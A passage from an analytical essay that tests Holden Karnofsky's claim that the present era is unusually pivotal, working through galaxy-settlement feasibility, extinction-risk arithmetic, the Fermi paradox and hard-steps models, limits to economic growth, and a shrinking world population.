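Expansion might never happen even if it is possible. Stross argued that any economic return would be uncertain and very distant, and that people who hold nature sacred might stop an enthusiastic minority from going. Michael St Jules, the commenter who put the probability of large-scale settlement near 50%, thought cost was the most likely obstacle. He added that the cost would rise if people refused to let AIs go alone, because expeditions would then have to carry food and oxygen.

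Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such explanations work only if everyone agrees not to settle the galaxy. A single willing group is enough to settle it, and they list candidates including religious movements, space enthusiasts, people fleeing a government and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies, had more than 10,000 members when it merged with another group.

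The strength of this reply depends on wealth. Launching the 500-ton machine would take twelve years of world energy use, so only a government or an alliance could do it, and its rivals would see it coming. If energy use grew a hundredfold, the same launch would take about six weeks of it, and preventing every launch would be much harder. An authority that prevented every launch would have to last as long as the technology did. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that its best strategy might be to send out "police probes" first, in which case machines from Earth would spread through the galaxy anyway. People alive when such an authority took power would have witnessed a decision about the galaxy's whole future, so their time wouldn't be ordinary even if the galaxy stayed empty.

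Settlements might also fail to last. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong doubted that a galaxy-wide civilization could be stable, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and more than four years to reach the nearest star system. The reader expected fast-spreading groups to dominate at first and then split into many competing civilizations. Armstrong and Sandberg expect less divergence, since probes that fly straight to their targets leave only a few generations of colonies between the founders and the last settlers. The reader's objection counts strongly against Karnofsky's suggestion that the first settlers could fix everybody's values for billions of years, but it does little to weaken the claim that the galaxy will be inhabited, because competing civilizations would still inhabit it.

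### How long humanity would have to survive

Extinction could keep humanity from settling the galaxy even without a technical or political barrier, and Karnofsky conceded to a commenter that this ending would not be particularly wild. The commenter had cited *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. The commenter subtracted the AI risk because an AI that destroyed us might settle the galaxy itself. That leaves a risk of 1 in 15 per century, or roughly one disaster every 1,500 years.

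This figure only approximates the probability of extinction. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse without recovery or a permanent tyranny, so the chance of extinction alone is lower. But the subtraction assumes that every AI disaster ends with machines settling space, so it leaves out an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down. The arithmetic is also slightly off, because independent risks combine by multiplying the chances of survival, which would give about 1 in 13.5. Some of these corrections raise the figure and others lower it, and 1 in 15 is adequate as an example.

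If the risk per century is r and stays the same, the chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − r)^n.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 500 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 71% | 0.1% | about 10^-30 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

The last column is a problem for the conservative view, in which expansion begins after 100,000 years. At Ord's level of risk, humanity would almost certainly never reach that point, so a person who holds the conservative view ought to become a skeptic. Karnofsky's own view, in which expansion begins soon after 2100, is hardly affected.

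The outcome depends on whether extinction or expansion comes first. If extinction has a constant chance r per century and expansion has a constant chance s of starting, the probability that expansion comes first is roughly s ÷ (s + r). With r at 1 in 15, a skeptic can be 99% sure that expansion will never happen only if s is below about 1 in 1,500, which means an average wait of at least 150,000 years. Neither assumption is bizarre. Someone who accepts Ord's numbers and thinks interstellar travel is extremely hard can be nearly certain it will never happen without the "wild" confidence that Karnofsky attributes to the skeptic, provided that the risk of extinction never falls.

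The commenter thought that humanity would most likely reach other stars within a billion years. They also guessed that, after our extinction, another intelligent species would appear about once every 100,000 years. They called that "really unlikely", but it would mean some 10,000 successors over the billion years that Earth stays habitable. The guess is surely far too high, since Earth has produced only one species that builds spacecraft in 4.5 billion years.

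### Whether the risk will fall

The best reason to expect the risk to fall is that it has not been constant. Our species is about 300,000 years old. At a risk of 1 in 15 per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 10^-90, and even at 0.1% it would have been only 5%. We could not have observed a history in which our species died out early, which weakens the inference, but the natural risk still seems to have been low. Most of Ord's total comes from recent technology. People may learn to control the dangers they created, and Ord expects them to. He gives humanity about an even chance of escaping existential catastrophe altogether, whereas a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century would reduce that chance to below one half within four centuries.

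Expansion could lower the risk, as Parfit and Sagan hoped. If three settlements each faced an independent 1 in 15 chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 1 in 3,375. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the dangerous period might be short, perhaps only a few decades from the first dangerous technologies to the launch of the probes.

David Thorstad argues, by contrast, that people who think the present very dangerous should expect a short future, unless they can show that the danger will soon drop a long way and stay down. If the risk per century stays at r, humanity can expect about (1 − r) ÷ r more centuries, which is 14 when r is 1 in 15. He finds the usual reasons for expecting a drop too weak. Richer societies may buy more safety, but that works best against the side effects of consumption, such as pollution, and much less well against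 an engineered disease that a small group could release. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but not reliably from a hostile AI or a war that follows the settlers.

Becker's numbers support Thorstad's argument. Three settlements count as independent only if each can survive without the others, and if a Martian society needs half a billion people to do so, it won't provide any insurance for a very long time. Self-copying machines might change that, though they are also among the technologies that could go wrong. I find Thorstad persuasive that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but a skeptic who is certain that nobody will ever settle the galaxy needs proof that it won't, which Thorstad has not provided.

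Suppose a person assigns 90% probability to a constant risk of 1 in 15 per century, and 10% to the risk dropping to 0.1% per century after a thousand years. If the risk drops, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the first thousand years and then a 37% chance of surviving the other 99,000. The overall chance of surviving for 100,000 years is then about 2%, compared with 10^-30 for someone who ignores the possibility of a drop. To push it below one in a million, a skeptic would have to be more than 99.999% sure that no such drop will happen.

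## Testing what an empty galaxy implies

A skeptic who wants to be nearly certain that nobody from Earth will settle the galaxy can argue that nobody else seems to have done it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which is far longer than even slow ships would need to cross it. Any older spacefaring species has had plenty of time to get here. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

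Karnofsky uses the paradox to argue that our situation is strange whatever we believe about it. He wouldn't find it so wild if we lived in a mostly full galaxy and knew from history that we weren't early. Nor would he if space travel, computers and the study of our own brains all looked hopeless, and any aliens we detected were equally stuck. DeBoer and Becker think we live in something like the hopeless world. Karnofsky thinks we live in neither, because expansion looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He explains the emptiness by supposing that intelligent life is extremely rare. In that case our species has already taken the hardest steps toward settling the galaxy, and we live "extremely early in the history of an extremely unusual star".

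The skeptic can reply that perhaps nobody has expanded across the galaxy because nobody can. To choose between these readings of its emptiness, we need to know how many civilizations should have arisen.

### Silence on the radio

The absence of alien signals is much weaker evidence than the absence of alien settlements. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

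*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) estimates the chance that we would have heard from another planet by now. In its model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "space age" in which its inhabitants send and receive signals. We hear from a planet only if it is close enough and its signals reach Earth during the 65 years or so in which we have been able to listen. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was under 42%, and it was under 6% if planets typically take as long as Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to reach the space age. Silence is therefore roughly what we should expect. But the model covers only signals, so it can't explain why nobody has come here.

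### Why one best guess misleads

The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of civilizations, multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those, the shares of these that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the paper Karnofsky relies on, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this creates the paradox, because using a single number amounts to claiming complete certainty about that factor.

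An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and each must pass two steps, the origin of life and the evolution of a technological species. Nobody knows how hard either step is, so suppose the chance of passing each one is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. If we use the middle value for both steps, we expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^-44. If we average over all nine combinations, the chance is about 53%.

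| Chances of the two steps | Combinations | Civilizations expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 million | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 100,000 | effectively 0 |
| Both 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 4 × 10^-44 |
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Both 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 10^-10 | nearly 100% |

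The average over the nine combinations is 11 million civilizations, yet the chance of an empty galaxy is 53%. A few very optimistic cases produce the high average without making the pessimistic cases any less likely.

Sandberg and colleagues did the same for the Drake equation, drawing random values for each factor many thousands of times. Using other researchers' published estimates, they found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Using their own ranges, they found an average of 27 million civilizations, but the chance of being alone rose to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

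Most of this comes from one factor, the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues centered their estimate on one origin per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They chose such a wide range because the time needed to assemble a molecule by chance can grow exponentially with the molecule's size. A modest uncertainty about how complex the first living things had to be therefore becomes a vast uncertainty about how long they took to appear. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. If the range for the origin of life is far too wide, all these figures are too high.

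One reason to think that life begins easily is that it began here. Most researchers follow the physicist Brandon Carter, who said that life on Earth is no evidence of how easily life begins, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) discusses a recent objection to Carter. The objection is that we should ask how likely life on Earth was, setting aside our knowledge that it exists, and that its existence then favors the theory that life begins easily.

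### How much the emptiness helps the skeptic

Sandberg and colleagues then updated their estimates to reflect that we have found no other civilizations. The failure to find radio signals raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only slightly, from 52% to between 53% and 57%. The absence of any settlement near us raises it to 99.6%, and raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 85%.

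The 99.6% supports Karnofsky less strongly than it seems to, because it assumes that civilizations spread through the galaxy if they exist, and the skeptic denies this. The same figures can be used to calculate how much the empty galaxy should help the skeptic. If we are alone in the observable universe, we were certain to see no settlements. Seeing none raised the probability that we are alone from 38% to 85%, so the chance of seeing none must have been about 38/85, or 45%, if civilizations do spread. If they never spread, the chance was 100%, so the Bayes factor in favor of "never" is a little over 2. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should end up giving a 31% probability to the view that civilizations spread.

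That does strengthen the skeptic's case, but it comes nowhere near certainty. Someone sure that there had been 100 other civilizations would get a Bayes factor of about 10^43, and could reasonably stop thinking about space settlement. To be nearly certain, the skeptic would therefore need a level of confidence about the origin of life that nobody can justify.

### A filter behind us or ahead

The economist Robin Hanson gave the name "great filter" to whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads across the galaxy. He listed nine steps in that process. Our ancestors have passed eight, and the ninth is the expansion itself. If the first eight are easy, something must reliably stop civilizations at about our stage, and we should expect it to stop us.

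We can test what the empty galaxy implies by adding a future step to the invented example. In this step, a technological civilization has either a 1 in 2 or a 1 in 100 chance of settling its galaxy, and we think these equally likely. Our chance of settling the galaxy is then about 26%. When we learn that nobody else has done it, the figure falls only to 24%. Even a 1 in 100 chance wouldn't explain the emptiness, because 100,000 civilizations would still have produced about 1,000 expansions. The past steps explain nearly all of it, because we had already allowed that the chance of getting through them might be only 1 in 10 billion.

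Sandberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their full model. The absence of settlements cut their median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of about 10^37 and left their median lifetime for a civilization at about a million years. They therefore think the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. But they say the conclusion could change if our uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that civilizations become detectable were radically uncertain. Similarly, if the worse of the two future chances in the example were 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 100, the emptiness would raise the probability of that worse chance from 50% to 65%.

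Some researchers still think the filter lies ahead of us. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation as the filter. Such a filter would have to stop almost every species that gets as far as we have, and evidence about one species on one planet can't show that it does.

### Expanders that nobody can see yet

Perhaps the galaxy only looks empty. In the EA Forum thread under Karnofsky's essay, William Kiely asked whether other civilizations might be spreading at nearly the speed of light. Karnofsky replied that we would probably still see them mining stars and building settlements, however fast they traveled. Kiely answered that we wouldn't if the light from those projects hadn't reached us yet. If a civilization had started much earlier, it would already be here, and we would probably never have evolved.

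Kiely's explanation works for distant galaxies but not for our own. No star in the Milky Way is much more than 100,000 light-years away, so a civilization hidden in this way must have begun expanding within about the last 100,000 years, or 1/138,000 of the age of the universe. Karnofsky said this coincidence was the key point, because two civilizations would have to reach the same stage at "almost exactly the same time". Kiely, who had raised the problem himself, agreed that his hypothesis didn't make reality seem any less wild.

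The coincidence disappears over larger distances. Suppose a civilization a billion light-years away starts to spread at 90% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light arrives after a billion years and its ships only 110 million years later. At half the speed of light, we could see the civilization for a billion years before its ships arrived.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model on this effect. They begin with "hard steps", developments so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet must pass n hard steps, its chance of passing them all grows as the nth power of the time available. They take n to be about 6, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars will outlast the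 sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. Unless planets around such stars are unsuitable, nearly all civilizations should arise long after ours.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we appeared early in the universe's history because expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for a species like ours to appear later. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, that they spread at more than half the speed of light, and that our descendants would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

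This makes our date less surprising when we compare ourselves with other civilizations. It doesn't change our position in our own galaxy's history, because each expanding civilization would end up with at least 100,000 galaxies, and nobody has yet claimed ours. The model also implies that we shouldn't expect even one other civilization to have existed in the Milky Way, unless fewer than about 1 in 10,000 goes on to expand. So anyone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of settling the galaxy should expect to find it empty.

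*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a model without hard steps. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading machines, the machines' speed, and the earliest date they could appear. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. Either such launches are extraordinarily rare, or we live in a region the machines haven't reached.

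Kipping points out that observers like us can arise only in the gaps. On one common way of reasoning, we therefore learn little about how much of the universe is full by finding ourselves in a gap. This also weakens the skeptic's case, because if settlers would have prevented our existence, we were bound to see none nearby, and the Bayes factor of 2 shrinks toward 1.

Expansion might also be hard to see at close range. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) hypothesizes that machines could spread without the huge energy projects that astronomers look for. Karnofsky objects that hidden aliens would be giving up the energy of every star we can see. He adds that their presence would matter to his argument only if they meant to stop us from spreading, since otherwise our position would still be wild.

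### Were there any hard steps?

Hanson and colleagues' account of our early date depends on hard steps, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether there were any. The idea goes back to Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans took about as long to appear as the Earth stays habitable. He reasoned that if intelligence were easy to evolve, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that on the few planets where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

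Mills and colleagues instead attribute the delay to conditions on Earth. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long term, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. Earlier developments had to wait for other conditions.

Hard steps should also have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues doubt that we can tell whether they did. Rival lineages may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first to succeed may have left no room for others. Biologists long thought, for example, that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent structure for photosynthesis. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had apparently done the same thing around 100 million years ago. If it had lived a billion years earlier and died out, nobody would know. Mills and colleagues present their view as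 a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the point about delays and keeps the hard steps. In his revised model, the last of n steps should come, on average, at

(n × habitable lifetime + total delay) ÷ (n + 1)

He takes the habitable lifetime as 5.7 billion years and the delay as 1.5 billion. Humans would then be expected at 4.3 billion years with two steps and at 4.65 billion with three, and they actually appeared between those dates. Without the delay, four steps would fit best. His candidates for the steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cell, and the human combination of abilities. With so few steps, Hanson and colleagues' case that we are early depends more heavily on whether small, long-lived stars have habitable planets.

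Karnofsky needs something in the past to have been very unlikely, but it doesn't have to be one of these steps. Even if Mills and colleagues are right about all of them, he can still argue that Earth itself is the unlikely part, since they allow that its size, chemistry and distance from the sun may have been unusual. If Earth is ordinary too, the empty galaxy becomes a serious problem for him.

### What a discovery would change

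Watson wrote in August 2025 that Earth is the only planet we know for sure has life. Spahn and Teufl wrote in November 2026 that decades of searching had found no alien signals, only a few anomalies that nobody could reproduce.

Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would be "a big update" away from his view, because whatever had stopped other species from expanding would also stop us. Suppose, for example, that astronomers picked up a signal from another civilization after searching a small part of the galaxy. They would be very unlikely to do so if civilizations were rare, so there would probably be many, none of which had settled the galaxy.

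| What we know | Our chance of settling the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other stars | 26% |
| Nobody else has settled the galaxy | 24% |
| Also, microbes arose separately elsewhere | 25% |
| Also, another civilization is sending signals | 1% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each also takes into account that nobody has settled the galaxy. The 1% is the lower of the two chances that the example allows, and it could fall further if the example allowed a wider range. A signal would therefore be the evidence that the skeptic now lacks. It wouldn't quite prove that we will be stopped, because the other civilization might have reached our stage only recently. Intelligent animals without technology would be weaker evidence, since they might be stuck at a step that we have already passed.

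Finding microbes makes almost no difference in the example because the other past step, from microbes to technology, can still be nearly impossible. It would matter much more in Sandberg and colleagues' main calculation, where almost all the uncertainty about the past concerns the origin of life. Mills and colleagues note that, if there is a great filter, finding ancient life on Mars would make it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us. Watson already suspects that microbes are common, so finding them would give him little reason to change his mind. To count as evidence, the microbes would need a separate origin from life on Earth, because rocks knocked off one planet might carry bacteria to another.

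Oxygen in the air of a distant planet would be more informative, especially together with methane, since the two gases don't last long together unless something keeps producing them. Watson thinks this could count against hard steps altogether, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis is one of his best candidates for a hard step. If astronomers found such air on most old, Earth-like planets, the origin of life and photosynthesis could no longer explain the empty galaxy. That would leave later steps, such as complex cells and human intelligence, and whatever lies ahead of us.

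## Testing stagnation and decline on Earth

Even if nobody ever settles the stars and AI turns out to be one useful technology among many, people might still live on Earth for hundreds of thousands of years. Most people probably imagine a future close to this one, and a skeptic could hope that it makes our time unremarkable.

### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts long-term futures into four families:

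- Extinction, in which humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls and people rebuild it, over and over.
- Plateau, in which technology stays at today's level, or rises somewhat further and then stops.
- Posthumanity, in which human life changes radically, for instance because people live for centuries or the population becomes enormous. This need not involve any change to human biology.

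Only recurrent collapse and plateau would keep the world recognizable for a very long time, and Bostrom thinks both become less likely the longer they have to last.

Of these futures, recurrent collapse would make the present most ordinary. If people rebuilt civilization a hundred times and had an industrial revolution each time, ours would be one of a hundred. But civilization would have to keep collapsing without everyone dying, and no rebuilt society could learn to prevent the next collapse. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in either extinction or a lasting escape from the cycle, there would be 20 cycles on average and about a 0.6% chance of reaching 100. As far as archaeologists can tell, ours would also be the first cycle.

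A plateau at today's level would mean that technology stopped advancing for good during the fastest change in human history. On a scale where Earth's history lasts one year, farming began a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago.

A plateau at some higher level is less of a coincidence, but it needs a cause. Bostrom finds no law of physics that would impose one. Difficulty alone would only cause delay, as long as researchers could solve the problem one step at a time. People might decide to stop, but every country would have to agree and keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. They couldn't enforce it with mind control or total surveillance, since those would themselves transform human life. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability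 that technology can provide.

### The arithmetic of 2% growth

Bostrom's argument concerns technology, which is hard to measure. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes a similar argument about the world economy. He assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries, and asks how long it could continue. Over 8,200 years the economy would grow by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

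The highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 trillion suns. Dividing that by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which he rounds up to 10^70. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. His assumptions are generous, since hydrogen is the lightest atom and a ship traveling at the speed of light for 8,200 years would reach only a small part of the galaxy.

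If we set the limit at one world economy per atom, the economy can double about 233 more times. The growth rate only determines how long those doublings take.

| Growth | Time to double | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 19 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 233 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 0.5% a year | 139 years | 32,000 years |
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 161,000 years |

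Growth must therefore either slow down, speed up and then stop, or end in a collapse. Karnofsky concludes that ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. In a footnote, he allows an exception for a world that repeatedly shrinks and grows back. Bostrom's hundred cycles, with two fast-growing centuries in each, would contain 200.

Fast growth also can't have started very long ago. If the average person today earns about twenty times what is needed for bare survival, and incomes had always grown at 2% a year, people would have been at the survival level only 150 years ago. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* puts growth at under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history. In an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, David Roodman found that the economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Science shows a similar pattern.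 In Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which starts in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500.

Karnofsky took the calculation from Robin Hanson. In a passage reprinted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, Hanson supposed that the world economy would keep doubling every fifteen years, which would multiply it by 10^200 over ten thousand years. In a book extract in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says that another million years of the last century's growth would multiply the economy by 10^3,000. That figure is too low for the growth he describes, since it implies a rate of only about 0.7% a year. At 2% a year, the factor would be about 10^8,600.

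Karnofsky also cites a calculation of a nearer limit, based on energy. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold every century. It would match the sun's output in 1,400 years and the output of all the galaxy's stars in 2,500.

Many readers of *This Can't Go On* responded, in effect, "call me in a few thousand years". Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the current growth rate has only just begun. This fairly defends the claim that our era is rare. But the arithmetic would allow 2% growth to continue for the rest of this century and eighty more centuries, so it gives no reason to expect a break in the trend in our lifetimes.

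### Whether value needs atoms

The calculation assumes that an economy can't grow indefinitely without using more matter. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". Once people have convincing virtual reality, he said, growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue forever inside simulations, where everyone could rule a private utopia. His readers replied that simulations run on computers, which are made of atoms. With limited computing power, people would have to choose between running more minds and giving each mind a better world. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) answered that virtual experiences were unlikely to be as astronomically valuable as endless growth would require.

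Toby Ord raised a more careful objection the same year, and a comment on the EA Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On* repeats it. Physicists conjecture that any region of space can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, one of those states must be the most valuable. But we don't know how valuable it is, so we can't conclude from the existence of a maximum that growth will reach it within 10,000 years.

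In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to show how far value would have to rise. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a "perfect year" is made up entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. He calculates that 2% annual growth would produce this much value in 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, and correcting this brings the date forward by a little over a century. After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be worth about 20 billion perfect years.

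Karnofsky admits that this isn't a mathematical proof, and the example depends on what he calls "really real" growth, meaning that people get 2% more each year of whatever they value. Statisticians use a less demanding measure, comparing each year's output with that of recent years at recent prices. By that measure, an economy could grow 2% a year for 8,200 years without anyone believing that the last year's output was worth 10^70 times as much as the first's. Measured growth might therefore continue for longer than he expects.

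This objection weakens his claim about growth statistics more than his claim about our era. If the numbers keep rising for 10,000 years because people have found experiences beyond anything we can imagine, the world has changed completely and the skeptic's future no longer resembles the present. If the numbers keep rising while life stays much the same, they no longer measure what made the last two centuries remarkable, such as the fall in child deaths and the arrival of electricity. If growth never ends, it is also possible that everyone who ever lives is early in history.

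### A long simmer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that 2% growth can't last and asks what would happen if it slowed down instead of stopping. In *This can go on, pt. 1*, he describes a "simmer scenario" in which the economy grows by 0.2–0.5% a year for 25,000 years, until people can reach another galaxy. After that, growth continues as fast as they can spread. He doesn't claim that this is the most likely future.

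If the economy grew 0.2% a year, it would double every 350 years. Patel guesses that a technology as important as the computer now arrives about every 50 years, and that at this growth rate one would arrive every 500. That would mean 50 more before anyone left the galaxy. So much change would make it hard for any group to fix its values permanently, and he concludes that "no century ends up being especially important".

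Patel's growth rates contain an error that weakens his own argument. He writes about the atoms of the whole Milky Way, but his figures fit 10^57 atoms, the number in our solar system. With 10^70 atoms, the economy could grow faster than he says.

| Matter needed to support one of today's world economies | Patel's rate over 25,000 years | Rate with the whole galaxy's atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | just over 0.5% | 0.64% |
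| One human body | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| All human bodies on Earth | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| The whole Earth, as now | 0.06% | 0.18% |

The distance he uses, 25,000 light-years, is to a small, disputed companion of the Milky Way that would add little new matter. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If people had to wait that long, even one world economy per atom would allow growth of only 0.006% a year, with the economy doubling about once every 11,000 years. That is slower than most farming societies grew, and much closer to stagnation than to a simmer.

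When Patel put the scenario to Karnofsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky doubted the distance but accepted it for the sake of argument. He said that two centuries of 2% growth followed by 0.5% forever would still make ours the fastest-changing time in human history, and that a lower rate would make the contrast stranger. He is right about the contrast, but that doesn't answer Patel's main point, that nothing done in those two centuries would settle the future. Patel could be right about that even if they were the fastest-changing centuries in history.

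### A shrinking population

The economy might also stop growing because there are fewer people to run it. The United Nations' 2024 projections show the world's population rising from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then starting to fall. Women had an average of about 2.25 children each in 2024, compared with 3.3 in 1990. The UN expects about 1.8 by 2100, which is below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself.

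In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world's population need not level off at its peak, though many people assume it will. If women go on having fewer than about two children each, every generation will be smaller than the one before, and the population will fall roughly as fast as it rose. On a chart of human history, the rise and fall would look like a narrow spike. Spears and Geruso point out that no country where lifetime births fell below about 1.9 per woman has since returned to replacement.

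An estimate of the spike's share of all human births can start from the 115 billion people born so far. About 17 billion of them were born in the last two centuries, at an average of roughly 60 million a year before 1950 and 127 million a year since. The estimate assumes that births stay at 130 million a year, about their present level, until 2050 and then fall by a fixed percentage every 30 years.

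| Fall per generation | Children per woman | Future births | Births fall below 1,000 a year around | Share of all births within 200 years of today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 40 billion | 5400 | 24% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 17 billion | 3300 | 24% |
| 40% | 1.3 | 11 billion | 2700 | 22% |

In each case, nearly a quarter of everyone who ever lives would be born within 200 years of today, before or after. This share hardly depends on how fast births fall, because a slower fall adds people both during those 400 years and after them. In the middle case, those 400 years are only about 1/750 of the time our species exists.

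Decline makes our era extremely unusual when measured in years, but quite ordinary when measured in lives, because nearly one person in four would live in this window. It's also the only future considered so far in which we live near the end of human history. In the middle case, about seven-eighths of all births have already happened.

The result depends on births never recovering. If the population fell to 1 billion and stayed there for a million years, with people living to 80, there would be another 12.5 trillion births, and the share of births within two centuries of today would drop to about 1 in 400. The strongest reason to expect a recovery is that birth rates differ between groups. If 1% of people belonged to communities that grew by half every generation, while everyone else shrank by a quarter, those communities would outnumber the rest within seven generations, or about two centuries.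 This would happen only if their children stayed and went on having large families, and many children of such communities have left. But a decline lasting a thousand years would require every group on Earth to stay below replacement, much as an empty galaxy requires every group to stay at home.

#### What fewer people would do to ideas

The economist Charles Jones worked out the effect of a shrinking population on living standards in a 2022 paper, *The End of Economic Growth?* He starts from the fact that everyone can use an idea at once. A new vaccine or a better engine design makes the whole world richer, however many people there are, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas. People have to produce those ideas, and in the model

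growth rate of ideas = α × N ÷ A^β

N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas, α is a constant that measures how productive people are at research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. If N keeps rising, ideas can keep growing. If N shrinks by a constant rate η each year, growth fades away, and the stock of ideas settles at

final level ÷ today's level = (1 + β × g ÷ η)^(1/β)

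where g is the growth rate today. Suppose that g is 2% and that the population shrinks by 1% a year, which is about a quarter every generation. If ideas never get harder to find, so that β is close to zero, living standards end up about 7.4 times as high as now. With β at 3, a value that fits American research since the 1930s fairly well, they don't even double. In both cases people stop getting richer while their numbers go on falling toward zero.

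The model provides the cause that Bostrom's plateau lacked. Scientific effort would cease because too few people were left to make it, without anyone having to impose or enforce a ban. Karnofsky described the same connection between population and ideas in the podcast. For most of history, more ideas produced more resources, more resources allowed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. A couple of hundred years ago, people began using their extra wealth to live better instead of having more children, which broke this feedback loop.

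Jones assumes that ideas come only from people. Machines that could do research would replace the missing researchers, and growth could continue or speed up. Population decline therefore makes such machines more valuable, but it doesn't make them easier to build.

### An unusual era and an influential one

An era is unusual if something about it, such as its growth rate or number of births, is very different from most of human history. It is influential if what people do then has large and lasting effects on everything that comes later. Someone who doubts that AI will decide humanity's future is doubting a claim about influence, whereas growth rates and birth figures measure how unusual an era is.

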